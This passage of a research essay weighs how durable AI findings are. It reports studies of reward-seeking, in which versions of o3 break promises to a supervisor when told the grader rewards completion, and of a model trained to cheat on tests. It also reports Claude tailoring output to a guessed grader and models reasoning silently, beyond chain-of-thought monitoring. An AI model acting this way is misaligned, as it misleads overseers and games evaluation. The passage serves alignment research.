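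Removing the same block from Qwen3.5-9B left accuracy between 76% and 100%, depending on the prompt format, because later layers could compensate. A researcher who relied on removal alone might have concluded that the block hardly mattered. In the 27-billion-parameter model, several blocks shared the function, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%.

The mechanism was fairly general. Granite uses a different type of recurrent layer from Qwen, but the team replaced the relevant blocks of a 7-billion-parameter Granite model with the block from Qwen3.5-9B. They fitted only simple linear maps between the models and retrained neither. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when they removed Granite's blocks without replacing them. The reverse swap worked less well, with 46% accuracy in a shortened version of Qwen that normally scored 75%.

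The move to hybrid models narrowed the finding about attention without refuting it, and the experimental methods carried over. But this was a mild shift, because hybrids keep some attention layers, while a purely recurrent model would have no attention heads to find. The task was also artificial.

### Will models keep showing their reasoning?

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and developers read it to catch bad behavior. This works only if a model needs to write down the reasoning behind that behavior, and that need seems to be shrinking.

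*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Dropout lost its use when training text became plentiful, and readable reasoning could similarly lose some of its value as models get better at reasoning silently. Developers had no reason to make text scarce again, but readable reasoning could recover its value if they choose training methods and architectures that favor it.

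Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into inspecting a model's internal activations directly. That would help if models stopped writing out their reasoning, but it relies on the findings about neurons and directions that researchers still dispute.

### Reward-seeking

A model whose goal is a high score from its grader, the process that evaluates its outputs, behaves just like a model with the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the two preferences are reversed. The researchers used training because the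 model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognize a test.

Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers applied the method to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
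|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also favored the grader's preference more as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents contrasted users with company leaders and mentioned no grader, the models' preference changed comparatively little. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

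Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because working out what the grader will reward helps a model in many training environments, whereas the intended goal differs from task to task. Training also cannot easily remove this strategy, since a model that guesses correctly receives full reward. Both arguments require only that developers train a capable model against a grader, so they would also apply to models that aren't transformers. The measurements above cover only OpenAI's models, but Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of reward-seeking in other companies' models. Early in training, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored its output to that.

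Other researchers are trying to put such arguments into equations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple version, each update multiplies the probability of every possible answer by a weight w and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average level z̄ of any trait z then changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w̄ is the average weight. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. If flattering answers get a weight of 0.6 and others 0.5, the average weight is 0.52, and the share of flattering answers rises to 0.2 × 0.6/0.52, or 23%. After ten such updates it is 61%. The grader need not reward flattery itself, as long as flattering answers tend to be better in some way that it does reward. In an artificial example trained with GRPO, the reward never depended on the trait, yet the trait spread when it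 correlated with the quality of the answers and declined when the correlation was negative.

The simple equation is an identity, so no new architecture can refute it, but that alone does not make it useful for forecasting. The basic equation of the neural tangent kernel also holds for any network, but it predicts the course of training only if the kernel stays fixed. Similarly, using the simple equation to predict many updates ahead requires knowing how the covariance will change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments like the one about reward-seeking, which are mostly qualitative so far.

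### A rough half-life

A simple calculation shows how the frequency of shifts affects how long findings last. Suppose 60% of findings survive each shift. Then 36% survive two, and 22% survive three. If a share s survives each shift and shifts come every T years, half the findings are gone after

T × ln(0.5) / ln(s)

years. The 60% is only an illustration. Of the 16 past findings compared earlier, 6 (38%) were absorbed into later practice and 11 (69%) at least escaped refutation, so the table includes those shares as well.

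| Share surviving each shift | Half-life with a shift every 5 years | Half-life with a shift every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 60% | 6.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 69% | 9.2 years | 4.6 years |

The five shifts since 2012 began about two and a half years apart on average. But most of them affected only part of the field at first, so for a typical finding, the gap between shifts that affected it may be closer to five years.

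Future shifts may come faster if AI speeds up research. O'Neill and the other two guests on the podcast thought AI could plausibly make researchers ten times as productive within two years. If shifts came only twice as often, a half-life of 6.8 years would fall to 3.4 years. If they came ten times as often, it would fall to about eight months.

But faster research need not bring more frequent paradigm shifts. O'Neill distinguishes research toward a measurable goal, which AI can increasingly do, from the open-ended research that produces a new paradigm. His example of open-ended research is Alec Radford's choice to train a network to predict the next word while DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. Nobody knows whether AI can do research of that kind. If it mostly improves existing designs, training recipes will go out of date quickly, but findings about neural networks in general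 may last much longer.

The calculation also assumes that every finding is equally likely to survive a shift. Suppose instead that half of them have a 90% chance of surviving each shift and the other half have a 30% chance. On average, 60% still survive the first shift, but 45% survive two instead of 36%, and 30% survive five instead of 8%. Nearly all of those left after five belong to the more durable half. Knowing what a finding depends on is therefore more useful than knowing the average half-life.

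### How far the comparison with past findings goes

Most of the past cases concern performance, and developers test claims about performance whenever they train a model. If advice about model size is wrong, someone with a better recipe will eventually get a lower loss. A false claim about a model's aims may not visibly hurt performance, because a reward-seeking model can do its ordinary work as well as any other. False alignment findings could therefore last longer than false findings about performance did.

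Many alignment findings are also existence proofs, which show that a model can do something. It will remain true that a version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time under those conditions, though that result may not represent later models. A single example disproves the claim that training never produces such behavior, but showing that the behavior is common or growing requires repeated measurements on new models.

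A finding can be useful without lasting long. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward research likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar turn by Google DeepMind's team away from fully reverse-engineering networks. If 60% of findings survive each shift and a shift comes every two and a half years, about 74% would still hold after 18 months. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model only needs a method to work on that model.

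Alignment findings about today's systems are most useful if the systems that determine how AI turns out are similar to them. If transformers become capable enough to do alignment research, findings about transformers need to hold only until then, provided that people can check that research. But if those transformers build successors of a different kind, people will need findings that also apply to the successors, and findings about incentives seem most likely to do so.
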